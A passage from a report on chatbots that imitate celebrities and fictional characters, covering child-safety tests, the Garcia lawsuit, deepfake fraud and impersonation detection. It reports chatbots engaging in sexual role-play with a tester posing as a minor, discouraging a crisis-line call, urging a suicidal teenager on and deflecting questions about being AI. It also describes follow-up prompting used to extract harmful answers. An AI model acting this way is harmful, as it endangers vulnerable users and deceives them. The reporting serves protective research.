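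The greetings also include darker themes, such as toxic relationships, and tend to portray the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters. More importantly, a greeting is only the first message, and a chatbot that starts with innocent fan fiction can later tell a child to stop taking medicine. Lee and Joseph did not analyse these later messages, which is where ParentsTogether Action found problems.

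The two studies are therefore compatible. If a hypothetical one in a thousand chats with imitations of real people went badly wrong, the site would be overwhelmingly benign and would still have produced 2.2 million bad chats. Use is also very uneven. The median character had 373 chats, while the busiest 1.6% accounted for over 80% of all interactions. The child-safety researchers chose only characters with at least 5,000 interactions, so their sample is closer to what users actually meet than a random sample of characters would have been.

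The crawl also found that only a third of the characters had a long description, and only 4% had a full definition, the field where a maker can spell out how the character should behave. In most cases, the model therefore had a name, a greeting and perhaps a line or two to work from, and filled in the rest from its training. The fan who published a chatbot of Rey, for example, probably never considered what the chatbot should say about antidepressants.

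One of the ten most popular characters, "Psychologist", had 197 million chats. It greets users by asking what brings them here today. ConductAtlas notes that Character.AI's guidelines forbid users to seek or provide medical advice on the site. Source credibility theory predicts that people will trust such a character for its apparent expertise, even though they have never met it, and a rule against impersonating real people does not cover it.

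### Licensed faces and voices

Getting a celebrity's permission solves the problem of consent, but it has not made the chatbots reliable. Meta's first celebrity characters, launched in September 2023, had invented names and the faces of stars who had agreed to take part. Tom Brady, the American football player, appeared as "Bru". When Fortune (2023) asked Bru for its favourite snack from TB12, Brady's own range of protein powders and snacks, the chatbot seemed not to recognise the name and said it preferred pizza and wings. "Zach", which had the face of the YouTube star MrBeast, also named pizza when asked about the flavours of MrBeast's chocolate.

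Meta said that the public should see the stars as actors playing AIs, and that the resemblance was limited and mostly physical. That describes the contract fairly, but users probably wouldn't see it that way, because the face is there to make the character attractive, and fans familiar with Brady's diet know that it doesn't include pizza. The mistakes were funny and harmless, and they came from far weaker models than today's. They still show that a character can have a person's licensed face without having any of that person's knowledge or opinions.

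More serious findings followed in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of which used voices licensed from actors. Meta had reportedly assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations. Yet its assistant, speaking as John Cena, took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. The assistant also engaged in sexual role-play in Kristen Bell's voice as Anna, the princess she plays in Disney's *Frozen*. Bell had licensed her voice, but Disney objected that it had never authorised anyone to use Anna in this way.

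Meta said the tests were so manufactured that the problem was hypothetical, but it still blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant and sharply restricted explicit conversations in the licensed voices.

The actors had apparently asked for the right protection, but it failed because nobody had built it into the software well enough. A star who signs such a contract could ask for the right to test the product before release and to withdraw the voice if it gives unacceptable responses. That would give the company a financial reason to prevent responses that might go unnoticed in a fan-made chatbot of the same star, so a licence can contribute to safety when someone enforces its terms. But users see only that the voice is official, so they probably trust it more than an obvious imitation, and in the spring of 2025 that trust would have been misplaced.

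### From bad answers to how often users meet them

When Meta dismissed the Journal's tests, it offered a figure of its own: over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that its AI gave to users under 18. That is one response in 5,000. It sounds negligible, and for a single question it is. A teenager who received 1,000 responses in a month, each with an independent chance of 1 in 5,000, would have a probability of

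1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 0.18

of seeing at least one. In practice, sexual responses presumably come in runs within a few conversations, so fewer teenagers would meet them and those few would meet many. The average also depends on Meta's own definition of sexual content, which outsiders could not check.

Outside tests can show that a chatbot exists, that an account registered to a child can reach it, and that it says certain things. A single transcript can disprove a company's claim that its system never does something. But these tests cannot show what share of users have the same experience, because the testers choose which chatbots to open and how persistently to prompt them.

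Follow-up prompting doubled the rate of harmful answers in a test of ChatGPT. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm asked ChatGPT 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs and self-harm from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes following up on each of the 71 safe answers, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction. This produced 49 more harmful answers, bringing the rate to 82%. Brinsa points out that neither figure measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer.

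The accounts used the ordinary ChatGPT, without a familiar persona. The questions were harder than most of those on Character.AI, so the rates are not comparable, but they do confirm that a chatbot can give a child dangerous advice without imitating a familiar character. None of the tests of Meta or Character.AI can show how much a familiar persona adds to the risk. Reuters did not compare the chatbot imitating Taylor Swift with one playing an invented celebrity. ParentsTogether Action tested both stock and famous characters, but discussed different subjects with each.

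A better comparison would use the same model, greeting and list of questions for Rey and for a heroine with a made-up name, and repeat each conversation many times. That would show whether the model behaves differently when it plays someone famous, which it might because the training text contains thousands of stories about Rey, some of them romantic. It would not show whether users trust Rey more, because the person typing in all these tests was an adult professional who trusted nothing the chatbot said. Researchers would need real users to measure trust, and they could not ethically give children dangerous advice.

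### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI's efforts to control its characters have long been piecemeal. After removing a group of characters owned by Warner Bros. Discovery, Character.AI said it used blocklists and acted on copyright complaints. Futurism found that most chatbots called "Sirius Black", after the Harry Potter character, were gone, but one called "Sirius Orion Black" still worked. A blocklist catches a persona only if its maker writes the name as expected. According to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, later restrictions applied more broadly to recognisable characters and figures. Even so, the child-safety researchers searched the site in 2025 and found chatbots of Moana and the X-Men, and the Kentucky Attorney General's Office complained of characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* on a site whose minimum age was 13.

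The chatbots' profile descriptions were no more reliable than their names. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Dupré (2026) recalls chatbots that were advertised as skilled in suicide prevention but romanticised suicide in conversation. One responded as if offended when a tester wanted to seek human help, and discouraged a call to a crisis line. Dupré calls Character.AI's moderation deeply reactive.

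On 29 October 2025, Character.AI stopped trying to make open-ended chat safe for teenagers and announced that it would end such chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. Fortune (2025) reported that they could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. To identify users under 18, Character.AI combined its own age-estimation software with checks by outside companies.

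The ban removes the situation in the ParentsTogether Action tests, in which the company knew that the user was a child. For users whose age it doesn't know, the ban depends on age checks, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about these as soon as the company announced its plan. A child who borrows an adult's account avoids the ban. Adults can still use the same characters.

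In July 2026, Terms.Law found that the company's terms for users still set a minimum age of 13 and did not mention the end of open-ended chat for minors. In its community guidelines, which ConductAtlas last captured on 21 October, the company still promised users under 18 a model less likely to show them sensitive content. A parent who read either document could reasonably conclude that a 14-year-old was allowed to chat.

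Two days after Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the site. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists celebrities, children's cartoon characters and supposed therapists among the personas through which the company had collected and kept sensitive information from users.

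Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle formed in November, won the bankruptcy auction of Character.AI on 2 December. Its bid of more than $32 million covers the brand, apps and AI models, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the technology, in a deal that the company says gives it no access to user data. Brinsa reports that Smirks and Pangs' original offer was conditional on a court order letting it take over users' chats without asking them again. A Delaware court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. If it approves the sale, the new owner will decide how to enforce the rules on impersonation and, within the law, whether to keep minors out of the chats.

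## What users report, and recorded cases of harm and fraud

Two studies from 2026 looked at what real users, not professional testers, tell each other about Character.AI's chatbots when no researcher is asking questions.

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, read 4,172 introductions that members had posted on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat service. Half the members gave an age between 13 and 17, and a third gave no age. Of those who gave one, three quarters were under 18. The researchers also studied 148 posts in which under-18s asked for new features or described characters they had made.

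In *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?*, Lopez and Taylor (2026) analysed 813 Reddit comments, nearly all from 2025, in which people explained why they used Character.AI. Two student assistants, themselves fans of various shows and performers, searched for the comments. The researchers read the comments to sort the motives, then used software to find words that often occurred together and to count words linked to particular themes.

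### What people want from a known character

The young people on Discord mostly described changing characters rather than one lasting companion. Their favourites usually came from games, cartoons and other fiction, and changed with what they were watching. One user's favourite in November 2024 was Cyn, from the animated series *Murder Drones*. By February it was Pure Vanilla Cookie, from the game *Cookie Run*. At least 59% of the under-18s had made a character of their own.

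Many users treated a known character as material for a story. They had soldiers from the war game *Call of Duty* open a bakery, and turned heroes into villains. Others insulted the chatbots to see how they would react. Familiar characters are useful for stories because users already know their voices and worlds, so they can start at once, and they don't need to believe what the characters say.

Trust matters more with what users call "comfort bots". These were informal characters, often from a favourite book or cartoon, that young people turned to after a breakup, during a menstrual period or before an exam. One character advised a user who felt down about a test to accept their problems and talk to a friend at school. Another user told Angel Dust, a demon from the cartoon *Hazbin Hotel*, about an upcoming maths test. The character put an arm around the user and said, without any basis, that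 they were smart.

This fits the attachment explanation of trust transfer better than the source credibility one, since a cartoon demon has no standing as a tutor or counsellor. The advice to talk to a friend was good, but Blake and colleagues note that it is unclear when seeking comfort this way starts to delay help a young person needs. They suggest the software could step out of the story when someone asks a fantasy character for real-world advice. If the Rey chatbot had done that when Emma mentioned her antidepressants, it could have sent her back to her doctor.

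The Reddit commenters gave five main motives: taking part in a fandom, finding a place safe from other people, making up for a lack of company, contact with real friends and family, and entertainment. Some fans found it comforting to talk to imitations of performers who had died. Some practised conversations they hoped to have with real people. Others said they were lonely.

When Lopez and Taylor read the comments, they often found attachment to characters, although it seemed rare in their word counts. Words from a list meant to capture attachment made up only 0.16% of the text, or about 40 words in all 813 comments. Lopez and Taylor doubt the list because people describe their attachment to a character in the same words they use for friends and partners. Words about help made up 0.4%, so few fans may have come for practical information, although that count could also miss a great deal.

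Several young people on Discord also complained that chatbots made unwanted romantic or sexual advances, even when the character was supposed to be a parent or sibling. A 13-year-old objected that all the characters kept getting jealous, regardless of their descriptions. These users were trying to avoid such behaviour, whereas the testers in the child-safety tests could be accused of provoking it. Blake and colleagues partly attributed the drift towards romance to the underlying model.

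In March 2025, Discord members ran their own poll on the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised. About 4,000 people voted, many of them presumably under 17, and 57% chose 17, the highest of the ages reported.

### Whether knowing it is an AI removes the bond

Neither study asked users whether they knew they were talking to an AI, but most of their comments imply that they did. They complained about the software's memory and filters, and asked for better tools to build characters. Many Reddit users said they liked the chatbots because no real person was involved. Some were too nervous to talk to people, and one had turned to Character.AI after most of their friends betrayed them.

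Lopez and Taylor think AI personas let users be with a favourite character and away from other people, a combination few other media offer. In the software analysis, "real people" was the word pair with the strongest statistical association, but this is weaker evidence than the comments themselves because the phrase is common in ordinary English. A label saying that the character is an AI would tell such users something they already know and value.

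People seem able to bond with an AI even when they know it isn't human. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites decades of research in which people formed relationships with artificial agents they knew were not human. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) describes fans of Neuro-sama, an AI character who streams video online. They accept that she is software but still call her a friend or a daughter. They also test her constantly, and questions and commands were the largest category of messages in her chat, at 26%. Neuro-sama is an original character, so this bond doesn't come from trust in an older figure.

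A *Call of Duty* fan wrote on Discord that it felt great "to think and imagine that Ghost is with me and protecting me". Ghost is one of the game's soldiers, and the fan enjoyed the feeling of protection while evidently knowing it was imaginary.

People react differently when they expected the real person. In December 2024, fans of the K-pop group ATEEZ saw an offer to win a call with the group, then found that the call would be with AI versions of the members. *Will Fans embrace AI-Generated K-pop Fan Calls?* (ean1994, 2024) describes frustration and a backlash. Some of the same fans might have enjoyed the imitation as a toy, but as a prize it replaced the singers' attention, which was what they wanted. Disclosure therefore seems to matter most where the person portrayed could plausibly be taking part.

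All this evidence comes from enthusiasts who chose to post in public. Someone who believed that a chatbot was a person would be less likely to say so on a forum full of people who build chatbots. The young Discord users rarely mentioned boyfriend or girlfriend characters, and Blake and colleagues suspect that embarrassment may be one reason. Nobody verified the users' ages or saw the conversations that the posts describe. The studies are a good guide to what keen users enjoy, but they could easily miss the few who are seriously harmed.

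### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), she accused them of releasing a dangerous product, failing to warn parents, and deceiving customers.

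The fullest public account of Garcia's allegations is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether her case could continue. At that stage, an American court has to treat a plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the ruling does not establish that her allegations are accurate.

According to her, Sewell talked to many characters, including a teacher and a supposed licensed therapist, but mainly to ones from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. The most important was Daenerys Targaryen, a young queen. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with her and that they both became depressed when apart. He withdrew to his room, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. A human therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

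The complaint quotes affectionate and sexual exchanges with the characters. In one, Sewell told Daenerys he would keep living so they could be together again, and she asked him to stay faithful to her. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reports that he is also alleged to have openly discussed suicidal thoughts with the chatbot. His parents took away his phone on 23 February. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys he would come home to her. The character urged him to come, and he died soon afterwards.

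The reply was dangerous because of what the boy apparently meant, although within the story it was an ordinary line for a queen waiting for her lover. If the boy had spoken of suicide before, as Garcia alleges, that was a reason for the company's software to stop treating his words as fiction.

The company and the other defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on free speech grounds. They compared the characters to those in video games and argued that users have a constitutional right to receive the characters' words. The court accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

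| Issue | Defendants' argument | Ruling of 21 May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free speech | Users have a right to receive the characters' output | Court not prepared, at this stage, to hold that the output is speech |
| Defective product | The app is a service | A product where the claim concerns the app's design, but not ideas expressed in it |
| Negligence | No special relationship with Sewell, so no duty of care | Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty, because the release created a foreseeable risk |
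| Failure to warn | No sign that Garcia monitored his use or read warnings | Claim could continue |
| Deceptive practices | No allegation that the deception harmed Sewell | Claim could continue, since Garcia alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Conduct not outrageous, and not aimed at Garcia | Claim failed |

The court also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which denied making or distributing the app. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and knew the risks from its own research.

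The case ended in a settlement, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused or contributed to Sewell's death. The court ruled only that most of the claims it examined were strong enough to proceed, assuming the allegations were true. The quoted messages are the most concrete public evidence, but Garcia's lawyers selected them. Sewell's diagnosed anxiety and mood disorder also make the cause hard to judge from outside, because distress could have driven him to the chatbot, the chatbot could have deepened his distress, or both.

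### Did it matter that she was Daenerys?

Garcia's case was mostly about design. She objected that characters stammered, appeared to be typing and insisted they were real people, and that the app did not verify ages. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also blamed the way the chatbots flatter users, remember what they confide and encourage long conversations. These features would work the same way with an unknown character.

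Some signs suggest that the familiar character also mattered. Sewell had many other characters to choose from but spent most of his time with figures from *Game of Thrones*. He called himself names such as Daenero and Jaeden Targaryen, which placed him inside the series' royal family. Blake and colleagues point out that he was talking as a character as well as to one. The series already supplied a queen with a history and a world where he could join her, whereas an invented companion would have started with neither.

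A lonely boy who liked the series would naturally pick Daenerys, and he might have become as attached to another character if she had been missing, so his choice doesn't show that her familiarity harmed him. Original characters can inspire strong affection too, as with the fans who call Neuro-sama a daughter.

A trial might not have settled the question either. The court treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about its design, and Daenerys's personality looks more like an idea than a design defect. Lawyers in later cases therefore have good reason to argue about age checks and human mannerisms rather than which character a child chose.

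It is also unclear what Sewell believed. Garcia alleged that he lacked the maturity to understand that the Daenerys chatbot was not real, and her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project said that "the deception is by design". His messages are consistent with his believing the chatbot was real, but also with deep absorption in a story he knew was fiction. The distinction mattered to the deception claim. It also affects the remedy, because a clearer label can correct a false belief but may do little about a bond that doesn't depend on one. Judging by the users on Reddit and Discord, such bonds are common.

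### Celebrity likenesses in fraud

Fraudsters who impersonate celebrities or pastors need their victims to believe that the real person is involved. In August 2025, Los Angeles television stations reported on a 66-year-old woman who thought she was in a relationship with Steve Burton, an actor in the soap opera *General Hospital*. She had received videos in which he seemed to address her affectionately by name. She sent more than $81,000, and sold her home for $350,000 because she believed that she and Burton would buy another together.

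Other frauds use a celebrity's likeness to recommend an investment. In March 2025, the Guardian and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, described leaked records from a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people, an average of nearly $6,000 each. Some had responded to online advertisements containing deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) of people such as Martin Lewis, a British broadcaster known for money-saving advice. The $35 million covers all the victims, so it overstates the amount taken through deepfakes.

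Criminals used Burton's likeness to exploit a viewer's affection, and Lewis's to exploit his reputation for knowing about money. Both kinds of trust transfer can evidently earn them a great deal.

These cases provide much less evidence about AI personas that hold conversations. The celebrity appeared in recordings, which could not respond, and in the Georgian case human salespeople did the persuading by telephone. A convincing chatbot or live voice clone could do some of that persuading, but neither case shows one doing so.

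Official statistics do not show how much this type of fraud costs. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but that total also includes losses to people posing as banks, government officials and technical support, and does not list celebrity deepfakes separately. It is based on what victims say they lost, so it leaves out anyone who is too embarrassed to report a fraud or has not recognised it. News reports are biased towards large losses, because journalists are more likely to cover a woman who sold her home than someone who lost $200 to a fake advertisement.

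## How well people and software detect impersonation

Detection matters to people who have to work out whether the real person is speaking, as the targets of the Steve Burton and Martin Lewis frauds did. It also matters to platforms, which have to find the imitations on their services before they can apply their rules to them.

### Reading the words of public figures

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily the public accepts invented statements by known people. The researchers took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists, business people and others had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions a panel. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the results appeared, answer each question as the original speaker.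 The model was given only the question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that AI had written any of them.

The participants judged the AI's answers more coherent, more relevant and more authentic (more likely to have come from the named speaker) than the real ones. The advantage in authenticity was large when they saw one answer at a time (an effect size of 0.55, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum), but fell to 0.28 when they saw the real and AI answers side by side.

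The panellists had spoken off the cuff in front of television cameras. Herbold and colleagues attribute the lower coherence of the real answers to this pressure, and Herbold called the setting "a bit unfair" in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*. Participants were comparing transcribed speech with composed prose, which accounts for much of the gap in coherence. It may also explain some of the gap in authenticity, if people expect a politician to sound polished.

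Participants rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers put it under the wrong person's name, so they did not simply accept everything. But in that part of the experiment, they also saw the biography the model had worked from, which would favour an answer built around it. The AI did at least as well when participants didn't see the biography, so the biography can't fully explain its ratings. Ratings from people who knew the speaker well followed much the same pattern, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion.

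Participants judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from the real ones. The researchers examined 50 of the differing pairs and found that the AI had taken a different position from the speaker in 13. They estimate that about 13% of all the invented answers misrepresented the speaker's view. Readers did not find answers that differed from what the speaker had said noticeably less authentic.

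### Imitating someone the judge knows

Someone who knows a politician only from television may have little to judge an imitation by, whereas a friend would know how the politician jokes, abbreviates words and changes the subject. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real and imitated replies to each question, and they put the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, given a short profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real replies. The imitations all used a small open model, so a leading model might have fooled the friends more often.

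*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. In three-minute text chats, 114 people talked either to someone they knew or to an AI imitation of that person, then said which it was. They recognized the real person as real 71% of the time. They mistook the best imitation, a small model with extra training on the person's messages, for the real person 44% of the time. The best general chatbot, which had a sample of the person's messages and a store of memories but no extra training, fooled them 25% of the time. A small model trained on only 500 examples did as well as that chatbot, and the researchers put its computing cost at under $5.

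Being close to the person did little by itself to help judges detect the AI. Accuracy depended on how often the judges texted the person and how much experience they had with AI, and even siblings struggled if they seldom texted each other. Judges could reliably identify the AI by asking about current events or the other person's surroundings. Asking whether it was an AI didn't work because the models stayed in character and deflected. Questions about current events are less useful now that chatbots can search the web, but asking what the person can see from the window should still work.

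In Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues' *Who are you?* (2026), a judge chatted with two people at once for up to ten minutes and had to identify which one was a particular friend. When another friend played the impostor, judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not statistically better than chance. The researchers then built an AI imitation of the lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages. Judges chose the AI over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI was more convincing than the friend or less convincing than the real author.

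The judges couldn't ask personal questions, such as what they had given the friend for a birthday, so they lost the obvious way to check. But unlike the target of a fraud, they knew that somebody was pretending. Only 6 of the 20 judges in the AI rounds said afterwards that they had suspected a machine. Others noticed that the imitation was overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times.

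A celebrity's fans are in a weaker position to spot an impersonator than any of these judges. They may know every film and interview, but most have never exchanged a private message with the star, so they don't know how the star writes one.

### Listening for a cloned voice

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a voice clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

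Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, tested whether listeners are better at detecting AI-generated speech when they know the voice well. Her preliminary findings, published by the British security research centre CREST, suggest that they may be worse. Her 120 listeners identified AI-generated speech 63% of the time when the voice was Donald Trump's, and about 73% of the time when it was Linus Sebastian's, who presents technology videos on YouTube. McVean suggests that a famous voice reminds listeners of what they already think about its owner. One listener called the speaker an idiot and concluded that it must really be Trump. Listeners who judge this way can mistake a fake for the real person if it behaves as they expect.

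Two voices are too few to settle the matter. Trump and Sebastian differ in how they speak and in how strongly people feel about them, and one clone may have been better than the other. A fairer test would use many voices and play each clone both to people who know the speaker and to people who don't. The University of York's *Michael Caine lends voice to York deepfake research* (2026) describes another test with a very famous voice, in which listeners compare real recordings of Caine with a licensed AI replica.

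Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that clones may be less convincing to a partner or close friend, whose memory of the voice is detailed and robust, but its experiments used only voices that the listeners did not know. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people heard a voice clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.

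Gohsen and colleagues cloned the voices of four television newsreaders, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC. The 30 participants first heard a short genuine clip of each newsreader. Watching for a sequence of digits on a screen while listening made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were more accurate when the voice accompanied news footage that did not show the speaker. The footage always came last, so practice may have helped, although the researchers found no significant improvement across the earlier rounds.

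*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, an online listening game that repeated a 2021 game with newer fakes.

| Test | Listeners | Voices | Fakes identified | Real speech identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREST | 120 | Donald Trump | 63% | Not reported |
| CREST | 120 | Linus Sebastian | About 73% | Not reported |
| Gohsen and colleagues, sound only | 30 | Four newsreaders | 63% | 70% |
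| Gohsen and colleagues, with footage | 30 | Four newsreaders | 71% | 78% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 472 | 13 speech systems | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | 138 speech systems | 71.2% | 64.1% |

Between the two games, people became hardly any worse at catching fakes but much more likely to call a genuine recording fake. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of all recorded speech. The later game used different recordings, so some of the change may come from the clips rather than the listeners. If Müller and Choong are right, forgeries of a priest or a money expert may not only deceive followers but also lead them to dismiss the real person's warning about the forgeries.

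Players improved a little with practice, from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, and levelled off after about 20 rounds. The game showed them the right answer each time, which is feedback they wouldn't get from a fraudster.

### Labels that vouch for a recording

A label might help people who can't hear the difference between genuine and artificial speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark the artificial parts of 20 recordings. About half the time, at random, a recording came with a note saying it was from a verified source, whether or not the recording was genuine. Some participants had also read that they were looking for the work of a malicious attacker, and others that they were evaluating a promising technology.

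Neither the note nor the story had a reliable effect on accuracy, which was poor throughout. Participants marked only 8% of the fully synthetic speech as artificial. They spent about half a minute less on recordings with the note, so it may have made them less careful.

Everyone in the experiment knew that some recordings were fake, which Erscoi and Kinnunen think probably weakened the effect of the labels. A false label could do more harm to someone scrolling through videos with no reason for suspicion. With 47 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

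### Matching faces and voices

Platforms cannot leave detection to their users, and they receive too much material for staff to review it all. One solution is software that compares new material with a reference sample from a person who wants protection. A neural network converts each face into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The software reports a match when the difference between the lists falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more imitations but also flags more people who merely resemble the protected person.

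YouTube began offering a system of this kind, called likeness detection, to creators in October 2025. A creator enrols with a government identity document and a short video of their face. The software searches newly uploaded videos for that face and shows possible matches to the creator, who decides whether to request removal. YouTube warned that the results might include the creator's own genuine clips.

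In 2024, Meta began testing face matching to detect scam advertisements. It first uses other signals to pick out suspicious advertisements, then compares the faces in them with pictures from public figures' Facebook and Instagram profiles. If a face matches and Meta confirms the advertisement is a scam, the company blocks it.

Neither company gave an error rate when it announced its system, so outsiders could not judge how many imitations would go undetected. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose a service protects 10,000 people and compares each of them with a million new pictures. At one false match per million comparisons, those 10 billion comparisons would produce 10,000 false matches. Meta's method first uses other signals to select suspicious pictures. If that step left 10,000 of the million, the same software would make about 100 false matches.

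Software can match a recording to a person's voice, but a voice clone is made to sound like its target, so a match doesn't prove that the person spoke. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends that anyone interpreting a voice recording consider three possibilities wherever synthesis is plausible: the same speaker, a different speaker or a synthetic voice. CREST warns that criminals can also use clones to fool the voice checks of banks and governments.

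### Detecting synthetic speech and text

A second type of software looks for traces of synthesis, regardless of whose voice it is. It needs only the recording, so nobody has to enrol. Developers train it on many recordings labelled real or fake, and it learns which features of the sound distinguish the two.

Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the human players in their game. It was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. It scored over 99% on four of the ten families of speech system, but only about 84% on fakes from systems that generate sound piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. People also found those fakes harder to detect than most.

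The 84% figure may overstate how well such software works in practice. Müller and Choong trained their detector partly on public collections of fakes, and they note that detectors tend to do poorly on speech systems missing from their training data, such as a newly released system that a fraudster could use. People and software also make different mistakes, so the researchers suggest having people review the recordings that the software classifies with low confidence.

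Herbold and colleagues report that a text classifier separated the real *Question Time* answers from those invented by GPT-4 Turbo with 89% accuracy. The panellists used phrases like "I think" far more often, while the model used a wider vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. A model told to hesitate and ramble like a live speaker would be harder to detect, and the researchers accept that more sophisticated methods may fool such classifiers.

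Either kind of detector would tell users nothing new on Character.AI, where everyone already knows the characters are chatbots. These tools are more useful once a clip or quotation has left the app that produced it, as with the false video of Pope Leo.

### Provenance marks

The maker of an AI system can add deliberate traces to its output rather than leaving others to look for accidental ones. Content Credentials, a standard supported by several large technology companies, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The signature makes tampering with the record evident, but a screenshot or a re-recording of the sound does not include the record.

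A watermark is part of the content itself, so copying doesn't automatically remove it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one for text in 2023. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest, and the model leans towards the favoured words. In a simple version with equal halves, a detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words, *g*, among the *n* words of the text, and calculates

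*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

Unmarked text gives a *z* near zero. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, *z* is about 4.2, which fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. If 13 of 20 words are favoured, the proportion is the same but *z* is only 1.3, and about one in eight unmarked texts would score at least that high. Chatbot personas often reply in a sentence or two, so a single quoted reply may be too short to test.

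A missing mark proves little, because anyone can run an open model without adding one, and a person determined to deceive will. If a mark is present, it shows which tool made the recording, and possibly when, but not whose likeness the recording uses.

### Searching names, pictures and descriptions

Personas on chatbot sites can be much easier to find than cloned voices, because their makers want fans to discover them. A chatbot of Taylor Swift usually has her name and picture on its page. Software can search names, compare profile pictures with reference photographs or drawings, and scan descriptions for signs of a known character.

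An exact search misses small changes in spelling, so programs often measure edit distance, the number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. "Tayler Swift" is one edit away from the singer's name. "Sirius Orion Black", the version that remained on Character.AI, is six edits away from "Sirius Black" if the extra space counts, and a threshold loose enough to catch it would also flag many unrelated names. A search for both words in any position would find it easily, but neither method would find "the wizard's godfather in Azkaban". Software that compares meanings could find that description, but it would also return more doubtful matches. Lee and Joseph's strict and wide searches for fandom characters on Character.AI involved the same trade-off.

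In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024), Yinglin Xie and colleagues searched chatbot app stores for apps that imitate others. Their program generated variants of the names of 1,000 popular apps in 14 ways, such as by misspelling them. It also compared what the apps did, to find copies under new names. Across six platforms, the researchers found 3,509 apps with look-alike names and 9,575 cases of copying. In the samples they examined, 18.7% of the look-alikes and 4.9% of the copies did something malicious, such as phishing for passwords or spreading malware.

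These apps relied on another app's reputation rather than a person's, so the percentages don't apply to celebrity chatbots. Still, about four in five of the look-alikes in the sample did nothing malicious, which suggests that an imitative name is a reason to look more closely but is poor evidence of wrongdoing by itself.

### How rare misuse produces false alarms

A detector with an impressive accuracy rate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. As an illustration, suppose a site hosts 10 million chatbots and people misuse 0.5% of them, or 50,000. A detector catches 95% of the misused chatbots and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

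| | Chatbots | Flagged |
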